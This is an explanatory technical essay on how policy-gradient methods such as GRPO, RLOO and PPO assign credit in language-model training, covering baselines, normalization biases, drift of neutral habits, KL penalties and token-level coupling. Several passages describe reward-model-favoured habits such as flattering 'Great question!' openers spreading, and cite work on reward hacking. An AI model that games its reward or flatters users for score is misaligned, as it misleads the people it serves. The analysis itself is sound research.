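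In one experiment, three options gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially chose the best option less than 1% of the time. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best option, though some took longer. With the lower baseline, the policy soon chose one option almost exclusively, and in some runs it was the 0.7 option.

A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so an update usually makes the sampled action more likely. The policy then samples that action more often, and later updates strengthen it further. Chung and colleagues call this behaviour committal. With a high baseline, most advantages are negative, so updates usually make sampled actions less likely and the policy keeps trying alternatives.

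These experiments used the natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its weights. For a bandit, this means dividing the update by the probability of the chosen option, so choosing an unlikely option can cause a very large step. With two options that give rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, 5% to 22% of runs got stuck on the option with reward 0, and the share rose with the step size. Chung and colleagues also prove that on some three-option problems, the baseline with the lowest variance can leave the policy permanently on an inferior option, while another with higher variance leads to the best option with probability 1.

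Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, explain the lock-in by how fast a policy commits. Suppose bad luck makes a policy choose the same poor option at every step. If the combined probability of the alternatives falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, the chance of never trying any of them again is

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac78\times\cdots\approx 0.29$$

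If the probability of trying an alternative falls more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, the probability of never trying one is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac34\times\cdots$, which shrinks to zero. The policy is then certain to try an alternative eventually.

Without a baseline, natural gradient updates make the policy commit to one option at an exponential rate. Subtracting the policy's current expected reward slows this to a less than exponential rate. As the policy settles on an option, the expected reward approaches that option's reward, so the advantage of choosing it again shrinks toward zero, and so does the reinforcement. Mei and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the policy then reaches the best option with probability 1. The variance is unbounded with or without this baseline, so lower variance can't explain this convergence.

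Most of this is theory about problems far simpler than writing text. The bandit results assume a separate adjustable number for each option, and the lock-in proofs depend on the natural gradient. Language-model training normally uses ordinary gradients, averages them over many rollouts and shares weights between prefixes. Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result on the two-option problem for the ordinary gradient, whose updates stay bounded, although they also saw committal and non-committal paths with it. Mei and colleagues extend their guarantee beyond bandits, but only to problems with finitely many states and a starting distribution that covers all of them.

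The guarantees also don't cover neutral habits. Mei and colleagues' convergence rate depends on the gap in reward between the best option and the runner-up. Writing the tic and leaving it out earn the same reward, so the gap is zero and the theorem gives no rate. In the table above, baselines of 0 (no baseline) and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so with small steps the tic's frequency should wander about equally far under both.

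*HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) reports a suggestive result from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained to diagnose faults in 5G networks. The experiment varied the weight given to answers with negative advantages. With that weight at zero, so that training penalized nothing, answers shrank to an average of 16 tokens and the final reward was 0.71. At a weight of 0.6, answers averaged 653 tokens and the reward was 0.83. At full weight, answers were also long, but the reward was only 0.72.

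With pass-or-fail rewards, dropping the failures multiplies the average update on each prompt by that prompt's failure rate, without changing the update's direction. The collapse must therefore have come from something other than a change in direction on individual prompts, such as noise, the new balance between prompts, or repeated updates on the same rollouts. Committal behaviour may have been responsible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

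### Dividing by the spread of the scores

After subtracting the mean, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can't give credit to a tic that is unrelated to every reward in the group, but it changes how much weight each prompt gets, and so which objective the average update optimizes. For example, if four answers have rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the mean is 0.5025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0043, so the advantages are about −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the fourth. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give the same advantages. Shrinking the gap further makes no difference until the standard deviation approaches the small constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

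Suppose all four answers explain the sky equally well, but the reward model scores one of them 0.01 higher because it opens with "Great question!". Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that answer the same advantage as the only correct answer in a group of four. Without the division, its advantage would be +0.0075.

The greeting matters far less when the answers differ in substance. If two answers are right and two are wrong, and one of the right ones gets an extra 0.01 for its greeting, the right answers have advantages of about 1.01 and 0.99, a difference of 0.02 compared with 2.3 in the tied group. A slight stylistic preference therefore has the most influence on prompts where the answers are otherwise equally good, and these prompts become more common as the policy improves. A random error of 0.01 in the reward model also produces a full-size update in a tied group, but such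 errors cancel over many groups.

When an exact checker gives every response in a group the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 problems with recorded success rates. A small formatting bonus would break those ties and determine the whole update from those groups.

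Liu and colleagues call the shift in weight between prompts a difficulty bias. They note that reinforcement learning code more commonly divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This scales every prompt by the same number, much like changing the learning rate, so a reward difference of 0.01 between otherwise tied responses stays small.

*Three Operations on One Number* works out the difficulty bias for pass-or-fail rewards. With large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate $p$, so a one-point gain on a prompt with a 5% success rate counts about 2.3 times as much as the same gain on a prompt at 50%. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) suggests that the bias can let the easiest prompts dominate the updates. That looks overstated given Bay and Yearick's algebra. With eight answers, an evenly split group still gets the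 strongest update. A group with one right answer gets 66% of that strength under GRPO and 44% without dividing by the standard deviation, assuming right and wrong answers differ equally in both groups.

### Dividing by length

GRPO's original formula also averages each answer's loss over its own tokens, which divides the advantage by the answer's length. This can systematically credit text that doesn't affect the reward.

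Suppose the policy has already made a mistake it can't recover from, so the advantage will be −0.5 whatever it writes next. Half the time it stops soon, for a total of 100 tokens, and half the time it rambles on to 400. Under plain REINFORCE, choosing to ramble lowers the logit for rambling by 0.25, and choosing to stop raises it by 0.25. These cancel on average, as they should for a choice that doesn't affect the reward. When the update is divided by response length, rambling lowers the logit by only 0.25/400, while stopping raises it by 0.25/100, so the average push is towards rambling. After a correct step, where the advantage is positive, the signs flip and the average push is towards stopping.

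Unlike the tic's noise, this push doesn't average out over more rollouts. Liu and colleagues describe the same tendency toward shorter correct answers and longer incorrect ones. Their correction, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of by length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with both methods. Answers grew longer with both while the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept getting longer after it levelled off. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's incorrect answers were much shorter than GRPO's.

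The comparison changed both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some evidence for that effect. A model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers, as expected from the length effect.

Liu and colleagues show that at least some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers may be a side effect of GRPO's formula, though many people had read it as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. They don't deny that longer reasoning can help. They also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, some of which predate GRPO.

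### Credit for lucky guesses

An answer can also be right by luck. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO gives such answers too much credit. With pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage of a right answer is $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the group. A lone right answer among 16 gets 3.87, while each right answer in an evenly split group gets 1. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses at random will get about four out of 16 right. The "spurious advantage" is the part of the credit that comes from lucky guesses. It differs from credit for an irrelevant remark in a good answer because it goes to the entire lucky answer, including any faulty reasoning behind it.

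Guessing is possible even on problems without listed options. In a common training set of about 7,400 mathematics problems, 56% have answers of a simple form, such as a small whole number. Always answering "2" scores 2.69%. (The paper also claims that picking at random among the ten most common answers scores 20.6%. No single answer scores above 2.69%, so a random pick can't either. The figure must be the share of problems whose answer is among those ten.)

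The account leaves out failed guesses. When the only right answer in a group of 16 gets +3.87, each of the 15 wrong ones gets −0.26, and the total is zero. If guessing succeeds less often than reasoning on a prompt, the average update favours reasoning, whether or not the rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation. The division gives more weight to groups with few right answers, where luck may explain a larger share of the successes.

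Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every right answer the same advantage and scales the penalty on wrong answers so that the two sides balance. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score on eight mathematics tests from 34.2% to 36.6%. Scores rose about six points on each of two multiple-choice tests, AQuA and SAT-Math, but fell three points on MATH-500, which has free-form answers. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the average gain was only one point.

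Other results from the same experiments make it doubtful that less credit for guessing explains SignBalance's gain. Dr. GRPO also gives a lone success less weight than GRPO does, yet it averaged 34.2%, the same as GRPO, and did worse on AQuA. DAPO keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation and reached 36.3%. RLOO and Dr. GRPO have the same advantages up to a constant factor, but their averages differ by half a point, so gaps of that size may be noise or come from details of the code. SignBalance also makes a prompt's update proportional to the share of its answers that are right. This shifts training towards prompts the policy already mostly solves, which could explain the higher scores even if the policy guesses as much as before.

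## When theory predicts that a side behaviour will fade

Suppose a run of lucky batches has made a useless habit more common. Will later training unlearn it? By the covariance result, the average push on a habit's logit after a given prefix is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z]=p(1-p)\,d$$

where $p$ is the habit's probability and $d$ is the average reward with the habit minus the average reward without it (leaving out the learning rate). The habit fades on average only if $d$ is negative, and how fast it fades also depends on how common it already is.

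### A habit that makes no difference

If $d=0$, the average push is zero whether the policy shows the habit in 20% of answers or 90%. The update does not depend on the habit's earlier rate, so if the rate has risen by chance from 20% to 35%, it is about as likely to keep rising as to fall back.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares the random part of this process to genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no effect on survival becomes more or less common by chance. In the earlier example, a tic that started at 20% typically ended about one percentage point higher or lower after 1,000 rollouts. After 100,000 rollouts with the same step size, the typical range is about 12% to 32%. If each response has 100 places for the tic, all governed by the same logit, 1,000 rollouts produce that range.

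Rad and colleagues tested the case of zero signal by making the reward a coin flip. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs, using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Right and wrong programs were rewarded equally often, so writing a correct program was a neutral behaviour. Average accuracy over five runs went from 12.8% to 13.4%, whereas it reached 20.8% when the reward was accurate. Drift predicts such a small change in the average, but the average doesn't show how far the individual runs wandered.

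### A habit that costs a little

If the habit lowers the reward by $c$, the average push is $-c\,p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times weaker at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.5$. With $c=0.1$ and the step size from the tic example, the habit's frequency takes about 95,000 rollouts to fall from 99% to 90%, and then 13,000 more to reach 50%.

The push is weak because few groups allow a comparison. When the policy shows a habit 99% of the time, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain even one response without it. In the other groups, the habit lowers every score equally, so subtracting the baseline cancels the penalty. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify a small penalty, but only in the mixed groups. If the responses differ in no other way, GRPO's average push against a habit is still about 18 times weaker when the habit appears 99% of the time than when it appears 50% of the time.

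Some training recipes discard part of the remaining evidence. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how DAPO keeps sampling until a group contains both right and wrong answers. This saves computation when correctness is the only reward. But if the reward also includes a small deduction for a bad habit, that deduction would have stood out most in the discarded all-right groups.

A small cost also has to compete with drift. With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of 50%, the random part of the habit's movement is as large as the systematic part after

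$$n=\frac{0.25}{c^2\,p(1-p)}$$

rollouts. For a cost of 0.01, that is 10,000 rollouts at $p=0.5$ and about 250,000 at $p=0.99$. In a much shorter run, such a habit is almost as likely to rise as to fall, and an observer could easily mistake it for a neutral one.

Training can remove a costly behaviour thoroughly if the policy starts with plenty of alternatives. In another experiment, Rad and colleagues rewarded correct programs 50% of the time and incorrect ones 60% of the time, so that being correct cost 0.1. Accuracy fell from 12.8% to 0.16%. (The real cost may have grown during training. Rad and colleagues note that a worsening model may write longer answers, and their software gives no reward to answers that hit the length limit.)

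### Common habits get more practice

A habit can be neutral at one point in training and not at another. Suppose the tic opens the answer in 20% of rollouts, and at first the policy picks the right formula half the time with or without it. Each rollout trains the choice of formula only after the opening it used, so the policy gets four times as much training on that choice after the plain opening. If separate weights control the choice in the two cases, then when the policy has reached 69% accuracy after the plain opening, it will be right only about 55% of the time after the tic. At that point $d$ is −0.14, and training makes the tic less common. A habit that began in 80% of answers would become more common through the same process.

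The push fades once the policy nearly always chooses correctly after either opening. It also weakens if practice after one opening carries over to the other, as it probably largely does in a network with shared weights. A tic that comes after the last decisive choice gets no such push.

Theorists disagree about how strong this tendency is among equally good solutions. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, the solution method with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the other correct ones. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) finds instead that GRPO preserves the initial ratio between correct solutions but leaves it open to random drift. The results differ because Rad and colleagues give each method its own logit, which grows in proportion to the method's probability as well as its advantage. In the other model, the probabilities of equally rewarded solutions grow by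 the same proportion. Real networks match neither assumption exactly, so we can't settle the question from theory alone.

The head start can outweigh a lower reward for a while. Suppose half of the answers are wrong and earn 0, 45% are right but contain a bad habit and earn 0.9, and 5% are right without the habit and earn 1. If each kind of answer has its own logit, the average push is +0.20 on right answers with the habit and +0.03 on those without it. The habit spreads at first because most right answers contain it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that probability can shift to mediocre outputs and delay progress for an arbitrarily long time. The proof assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients.

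### A habit the reward model prefers

If the reward model scores greetings slightly higher, $d$ is positive and greetings become more common. Without a KL penalty, training keeps pushing their frequency up as long as it is below 100%. Better credit assignment wouldn't prevent this, because greetings do raise the score. A lower-variance baseline or a method that identified exactly which tokens earned the score would make the greeting's growth more reliable.

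A habit grows from a low rate as slowly as it declines from a high one. With an uplift of 0.1 and the same step size as before, a habit takes about 108,000 rollouts to go from 1% to 50%. A short RLHF run may therefore end before a habit becomes noticeable, even if the reward model has rewarded it from the start.

If the policy almost never shows a habit, the reward model's score for that habit has little effect on training. Shang and colleagues consider two reward functions that differ only on outputs with very low initial probability, and prove that the resulting policies stay close together for a given length of training. This holds even with exact gradients, which include every possible output, because each output's contribution is multiplied by its probability. The guarantee weakens exponentially as training gets longer, so it is of little use for long runs. In Rad and colleagues' model,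 a mode of answering that starts with a probability of exactly zero can never appear.

### A habit in contexts that training never samples

Suppose a model adds an odd disclaimer to its answers to tax questions in Portuguese, and training contains no such questions. The RLHF objective in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages both the reward and the KL penalty over the training prompts, so neither acts directly on the disclaimer, no matter how much it would lower the reward if the reward model scored it.

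The same can happen within a prompt. A policy may have a characteristic way of continuing after a certain mistake. Once training stops the policy from making that mistake, the rollouts no longer include the continuation, so the behaviour remains in the weights without any training pressure on it. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes a similar effect in image generators, where regions that the model stops sampling lose their gradient signal.

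The habit can still change through the weights it shares with other contexts. Training on tax questions in Spanish might reduce the Portuguese disclaimer or spread it. The outcome depends on what training rewards in Spanish and on how the network represents the two languages, so knowing that the disclaimer is useless in Portuguese doesn't help predict it.

### The KL penalty as a restoring force

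A KL penalty gives training a reason to return a neutral habit to its old rate. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, training maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, which requires $R(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ to be the same for every answer. Solving for the policy gives

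$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

If a habit changes the reward by a fixed amount $d$, the penalty and the reward balance when the habit's odds are $e^{d/\beta}$ times its odds in the reference model. With an uplift of 0.1 and $\beta=0.05$, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. A habit that the reference model shows in 1% of answers settles at about 7%, instead of growing towards 100%. For a neutral habit that leaves the scores unchanged, the factor is 1, so it returns to its reference rate after the same prefix. (Its overall rate can still change if the policy now produces different prefixes.)

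The penalty also preserves habits that lower the reward if the reference model already had them. With the same $\beta$, a habit that lowers the reward by 0.1 settles at about 12% if it starts at 50%, and at about 93% if it starts at 99%, even with unlimited training.

The formula gives the endpoint but not the time it takes to get there. On a habit with its own logit $z$, the penalty exerts a push of

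$$-\beta\,p(1-p)\,(z-z_{\text{ref}})$$

which is the push from a cost of $\beta(z-z_{\text{ref}})$. Suppose a neutral tic has drifted from 20% to 40%. With $\beta=0.05$, the penalty is equivalent to a cost of about 0.05, and its effect becomes as large as the sampling noise after about 430 rollouts. With $\beta=0.001$, that takes about a million. The factor $p(1-p)$ also appears here, so the penalty has trouble bringing back a habit that has drifted almost all the way to 100%.

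The protection a given $\beta$ provides depends on the reward gap. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few actions, because the optimum gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference model does. But those probabilities can be very small. If $\beta$ were 0.01 in the example of the 1% habit, the uplift of 0.1 would raise the habit above 99%. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove more generally that a large enough gap relative to $\beta$ concentrates the optimum on a single reasoning strategy. They also report that accuracy eventually collapsed in long RLVR runs on Qwen and Phi models, including runs with a KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the penalty opposes a pressure created by maximizing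 expected reward, and that developers must tune it carefully.

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if training reaches the optimum each time, $k$ rounds have the same endpoint as one round with the penalty reduced to $\beta/k$. The 1% habit would reach 7% in the first round, 36% in the second and 80% in the third. If a neutral habit has drifted, the penalty no longer pulls it back to its original rate after a reset, because the drifted rate becomes the reference rate.

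Many recent RLVR recipes, including DAPO, drop the KL penalty so that the policy can move further from the starting model. But without the penalty, nothing returns a habit that doesn't affect reward to its original frequency.

### When all the answers score alike

The slow correction of near-universal habits is an instance of a more general result. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most

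$$6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the logits are to the weights, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's answers to that prompt. If all the likely answers score about the same, the gradient is close to zero, even if they all score badly. Razin and colleagues mention attempts to reverse an existing behaviour as a case where this can cause trouble. If the answers differ only in a habit that costs $c$, then $\sigma=c\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 0.01 for a habit at 99% that costs 0.1. Other differences in quality would increase $\sigma$ and the gradient, but they wouldn't strengthen the push on the habit itself.

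The experiments used GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts on which the untrained model's answers scored poorly and almost identically. The model often continued the input text when it should have answered a question or described a table, a habit that is harmful when it happens close to 100% of the time. On two of these datasets, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread of rewards and how much its average reward changed was 0.48 and 0.46 under PPO, but only 0.05 and 0.16 under supervised training on example answers.

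PPO might have failed on those prompts only because it never sampled a good answer. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built small classification tasks in which they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained networks on randomly added labels, then rewarded a single correct label per example. When the network had not already learned to give that label, reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training succeeded quickly. In a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning takes time that grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$, while supervised training time grows only with the logarithm of $1/\sigma$.

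Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output did not help on the question-answering dataset. A supervised phase before PPO raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54, and on some datasets a much shorter phase with 1% of the examples reached 96% of the full phase's reward. This suggests that when a policy almost always shows a habit, it should first be trained on a few examples without the habit, so that later rollouts include responses both with and without it to compare.

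*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* extends the result from single gradients to training time. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected value of any reward function by a fixed amount grows as the variance of the training reward shrinks. The theorem also applies to a function that equals 1 when a habit is absent and 0 when it is present, so it limits how fast training can remove the habit. It assumes exact gradients, so it doesn't limit random drift, and it doesn't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

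The accompanying experiments trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO, using several reward models. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models whose scores were more spread out. A reward model can therefore rank answers with a bad habit below those without it and still remove the habit slowly.

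### What an experimenter would see

The cases should produce different patterns when a researcher repeats a run with several random seeds and measures the habit after the same prefixes each time.

| Habit | Average over seeds, no KL penalty | Individual seeds | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | stays near its starting rate | spread out in both directions as training goes on | return towards the reference rate |
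| Costly | falls, very slowly at first if it starts near 100% | mostly fall once the cost outweighs the noise | settle below the reference rate |
| Preferred by the reward model | rises, slowly at first if it starts near 0% | mostly rise once the uplift outweighs the noise | settle above the reference rate |
| Only in unsampled contexts | changes only through shared weights | may move either way | no direct effect |

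If a supposedly neutral habit becomes less common in nearly every seed without a KL penalty, something must be reducing it. The habit may slightly lower the reward, the policy may have had more practice without it, or updates on other text may suppress it through shared weights. A researcher can test directly whether the habit lowers the reward by taking prefixes from the run, forcing the habit in half of the continuations, blocking it in the rest, and comparing the average rewards. Small effects require many samples. If the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes about 20,000 continuations of each kind for a difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors.

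## Token-level measurements inside training runs

The covariance result concerns averages over many rollouts, but each update uses a single batch. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models on mathematics with GRPO and computed the probability of every token in a batch before and after the update. For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved opposite to the sign of the token's advantage, so many tokens in right answers became less likely and many in wrong answers became more likely.

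### Token flipping

Cheng and colleagues call this mismatch token flipping. They count a token as boosted if its log-probability rises by more than one millionth, suppressed if it falls by more than that, and stable otherwise. Right and wrong answers had very similar proportions of each, and the changes were about as large in both. Knowing that an answer was right therefore helps little in predicting whether a given token in it will become more or less likely.

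The threshold is so low that trivial changes count as much as large ones. But rounding error can't explain the pattern, because flipping largely disappeared when the update used only the right answers. Something in the wrong answers was lowering the probability of tokens in the right ones.

Earlier work had found a similar effect on whole answers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) uses the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases in which a correct answer's probability barely rises, or even falls, during training. For models that learn to use a search engine, a theorem in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links the effect to improbable wrong answers that closely resemble the right ones.

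### How one token moves another

Write $g_j$ for the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability with respect to the weights, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $N$ for the number of tokens in the batch. For a small step, the token's log-probability changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log p_j\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j\,\lVert g_j\rVert^2+\sum_{k\neq j}A_k\,\langle g_j,g_k\rangle\Big)$$

The token's own term, $A_j\lVert g_j\rVert^2$, always has the same sign as its advantage. The sum is the combined effect of the other tokens in the batch, which Cheng and colleagues call coupling. A token flips when the coupling has the opposite sign from the token's own term and a larger magnitude.

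Computing the coupling for the whole network takes a lot of compute, so they approximated it with the output layer alone. For that layer, the coupling is the similarity of the network's internal representations at the two positions multiplied by the similarity of its prediction errors. If the same token appears at both positions with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the error similarity is about $(1-p)(1-q)$, or somewhat larger if the positions also share their likely alternatives. This formula gives 0.42 for two occurrences of "thus" at 30% and 40%, and 0.0002 for two at 98% and 99%.

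For different tokens, the second factor is usually close to zero, but not when the policy is choosing between the same alternatives at both positions. For example, if "thus" and "so" each have a probability of 0.5 at both positions, the factor between "thus" at one and "so" at the other is −0.5, and penalizing "thus" in a wrong answer makes "so" more likely in a right one. In the measurements, the sizeable factors came mainly from identical tokens, and the coupling was strongest where the policy was uncertain at both positions.

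Suppose a group has two right answers and six wrong ones. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If "thus" appears once in one right answer and once in each wrong one, in contexts so similar that an update to one occurrence affects them all equally, the advantages add up to −1.73, and "thus" becomes less likely even in the right answer.

To check whether coupling affects actual updates, Cheng and colleagues picked a token, removed a set of other tokens from the loss, and compared the picked token's log-probability after the normal and the reduced update. Randomly chosen tokens had raised it 50% of the time, as expected by chance. Tokens identical to the picked one that the policy had also predicted with low confidence had raised it 75% of the time. Sets that met only one of these two conditions did so 66% and 43% of the time.

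The test used plain gradient descent because the usual optimizer, Adam, starts with steps of almost equal size for every weight, which hides differences between tokens. The test is therefore good evidence that the coupling exists, but weaker evidence of how much it matters under Adam. Updating the output layer alone moved about 70% of tokens in the same direction as updating the whole network, so the output layer captures only part of the effect.

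### Text that every answer shares

The cancellation hypothesis is that coupling turns one score per answer into something like credit for individual tokens. If all four answers about the sky open with "Great question!", the pushes on that phrase are +0.9, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.8, which cancel because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Text that is more typical of the right answers keeps some of its reinforcement.

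For text that every answer contains, this cancellation happens within each update. The noise from a stray remark in only one answer has to average out over later batches. Neither kind of cancellation makes the habit less common, so a greeting in all four answers stays as common as it was.

Cheng and colleagues describe what remains after averaging as the covariance between the advantage and the presence of a feature. More precisely, the gradient depends on how much more often a token appears than the policy predicted from its prefix, so a word like "basically" that merely tends to follow correct choices is still not reinforced on average.

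The experimenters tested what the wrong answers contribute by comparing the full GRPO update with an update on the right answers alone, using the same checkpoint and batch. The update on right answers alone mainly raised the probability of template and formatting tokens. The full update shifted the increase towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that connect steps of reasoning.

This comparison may show only a reduction in noise. With pass-or-fail rewards, leaving out the wrong answers doesn't change the average direction of the update on a prompt, and a neutral template word gets no average push in either case. But in a single batch, an update on right answers alone raises the probability of most words in those answers, including the template words. In the full update, wrong answers containing the same words offset this increase. The comparison doesn't establish that training on right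 answers alone would entrench the template words over a long run.

### Do the boosted tokens matter more?

A direct way to measure a token's usefulness is to force it and see how often the answer succeeds. For each sampled token, Cheng and colleagues generated 256 continuations that began with the token and 256 from the same prefix without forcing it. They divided the difference in average reward by $1-p$, because each unforced continuation also begins with the token with probability $p$. The result estimates how much the token raises average reward compared with what the policy would otherwise have written.

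Boosted tokens had a higher average value than suppressed ones, in both right and wrong answers. So the flips aren't arbitrary, and a wrong answer can contain useful tokens that the update correctly makes more likely. But the gap is small enough that the paper plots it in thousandths, where 0.001 means one extra success per 1,000 continuations. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error for a single token is about 0.044, so a gap this small shows up only in averages over thousands of tokens. A great many of the boosted tokens could still be useless.

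The gap between boosted and suppressed tokens grew as the batch increased from 16 to 96 and the rollouts per prompt from one to eight, most clearly among the most valuable quarter of tokens. It also grew when the experimenters repeated the update on the same batch. When nearly all the answers were wrong, or nearly all were right, the gap shrank and sometimes turned negative, meaning that the update boosted tokens that were worse on average than the ones it suppressed.

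RLHF may partly avoid this last problem, because a reward model's scores rarely tie and almost every group has answers that score above and below its mean. When the answers are equally good, though, the signal left after cancellation may reflect only differences in style.

### Keeping right and wrong answers together

Training software often splits a batch of rollouts into smaller batches by token count. Answers to the same prompt can then fall into different updates, and because the policy changes between updates, their gradient contributions no longer cancel exactly. Cheng and colleagues tried keeping all the answers to a prompt in one update, and separately tried waiting until a batch contained enough right and wrong answers. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

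| Model | Ordinary batches | Prompts kept together | Right and wrong balanced | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The gain of 7.2 points on the largest model overstates the benefit, because the run with ordinary batches collapsed during training. The 4-billion-parameter model, whose baseline score was the highest, gained only 1.7 points, and the table gives no spread over repeated runs. (For the smallest model, the balancing rule requires more than a quarter of the batch to be right and more than a quarter to be wrong. For the other two, the rule as written requires more than half of each, which is impossible, so it presumably means equal numbers.)

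Putting right and wrong answers into separate updates had the opposite effect and lowered performance substantially. This result and the table suggest that cancellation makes training more stable. The result is only indirect evidence about side behaviours, since a benchmark score would hardly change if a greeting became more common.

### Unlikely tokens in right answers

If a token appears only once, in a right answer, at a position where the policy nearly always writes something else, no wrong answer contains the same token to cancel the credit it receives. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, call these spurious tokens and blame them for the instability of long training runs. In one case, after the words "Here is a Python", the policy sampled "calculation", which had a probability of 0.02%, compared with 52% for "program" and 31% for "code".

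The policy's confidence makes the update larger. For a sampled token of probability $p$, the squared length of the gradient on the logits is

$$A^2\Big(1-2p+\sum_v \pi(v)^2\Big)$$

For a very unlikely token, this is about $2A^2$ if the policy puts nearly all its probability on one other token, and about $A^2$ if it spreads its probability thinly over many. In the first case, the update raises the unlikely token's logit by almost $A$ and lowers the likely one's by almost as much.

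In a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, unlikely tokens at positions where the model was confident had the largest average gradients, 16.7% above those of more likely tokens at uncertain positions. They made up only about 0.01% of all tokens for most of training, so the size of their gradients can't dominate an update. If these tokens do destabilize training, the cause must be the direction of their gradients or their accumulated effect. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that unlikely tokens have the most variable probability ratios and are therefore more likely to be clipped, which limits some of their effect when PPO-style training reuses rollouts.

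The paper's method, STAPO, removes a token from the loss if the answer was right, the token's probability was below 0.002, and the policy's uncertainty at that position was in the lower 80% of the batch. The rest of its objective is the same as that of JustRL, a simple variant of GRPO. The table shows both methods' average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with unrestricted sampling and with sampling that excludes the least likely tokens.

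| Model | JustRL, unrestricted | STAPO, unrestricted | JustRL, restricted | STAPO, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.2 | 38.2 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.7 | 58.8 | 56.1 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.7 | 64.4 | 67.1 | 68.7 |

Masking added eight or nine points under unrestricted sampling, but only about two to four when the sampling rule already excluded stray tokens. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the policy writing fewer stray tokens. Liu and colleagues explain the smaller gain in a similar way.

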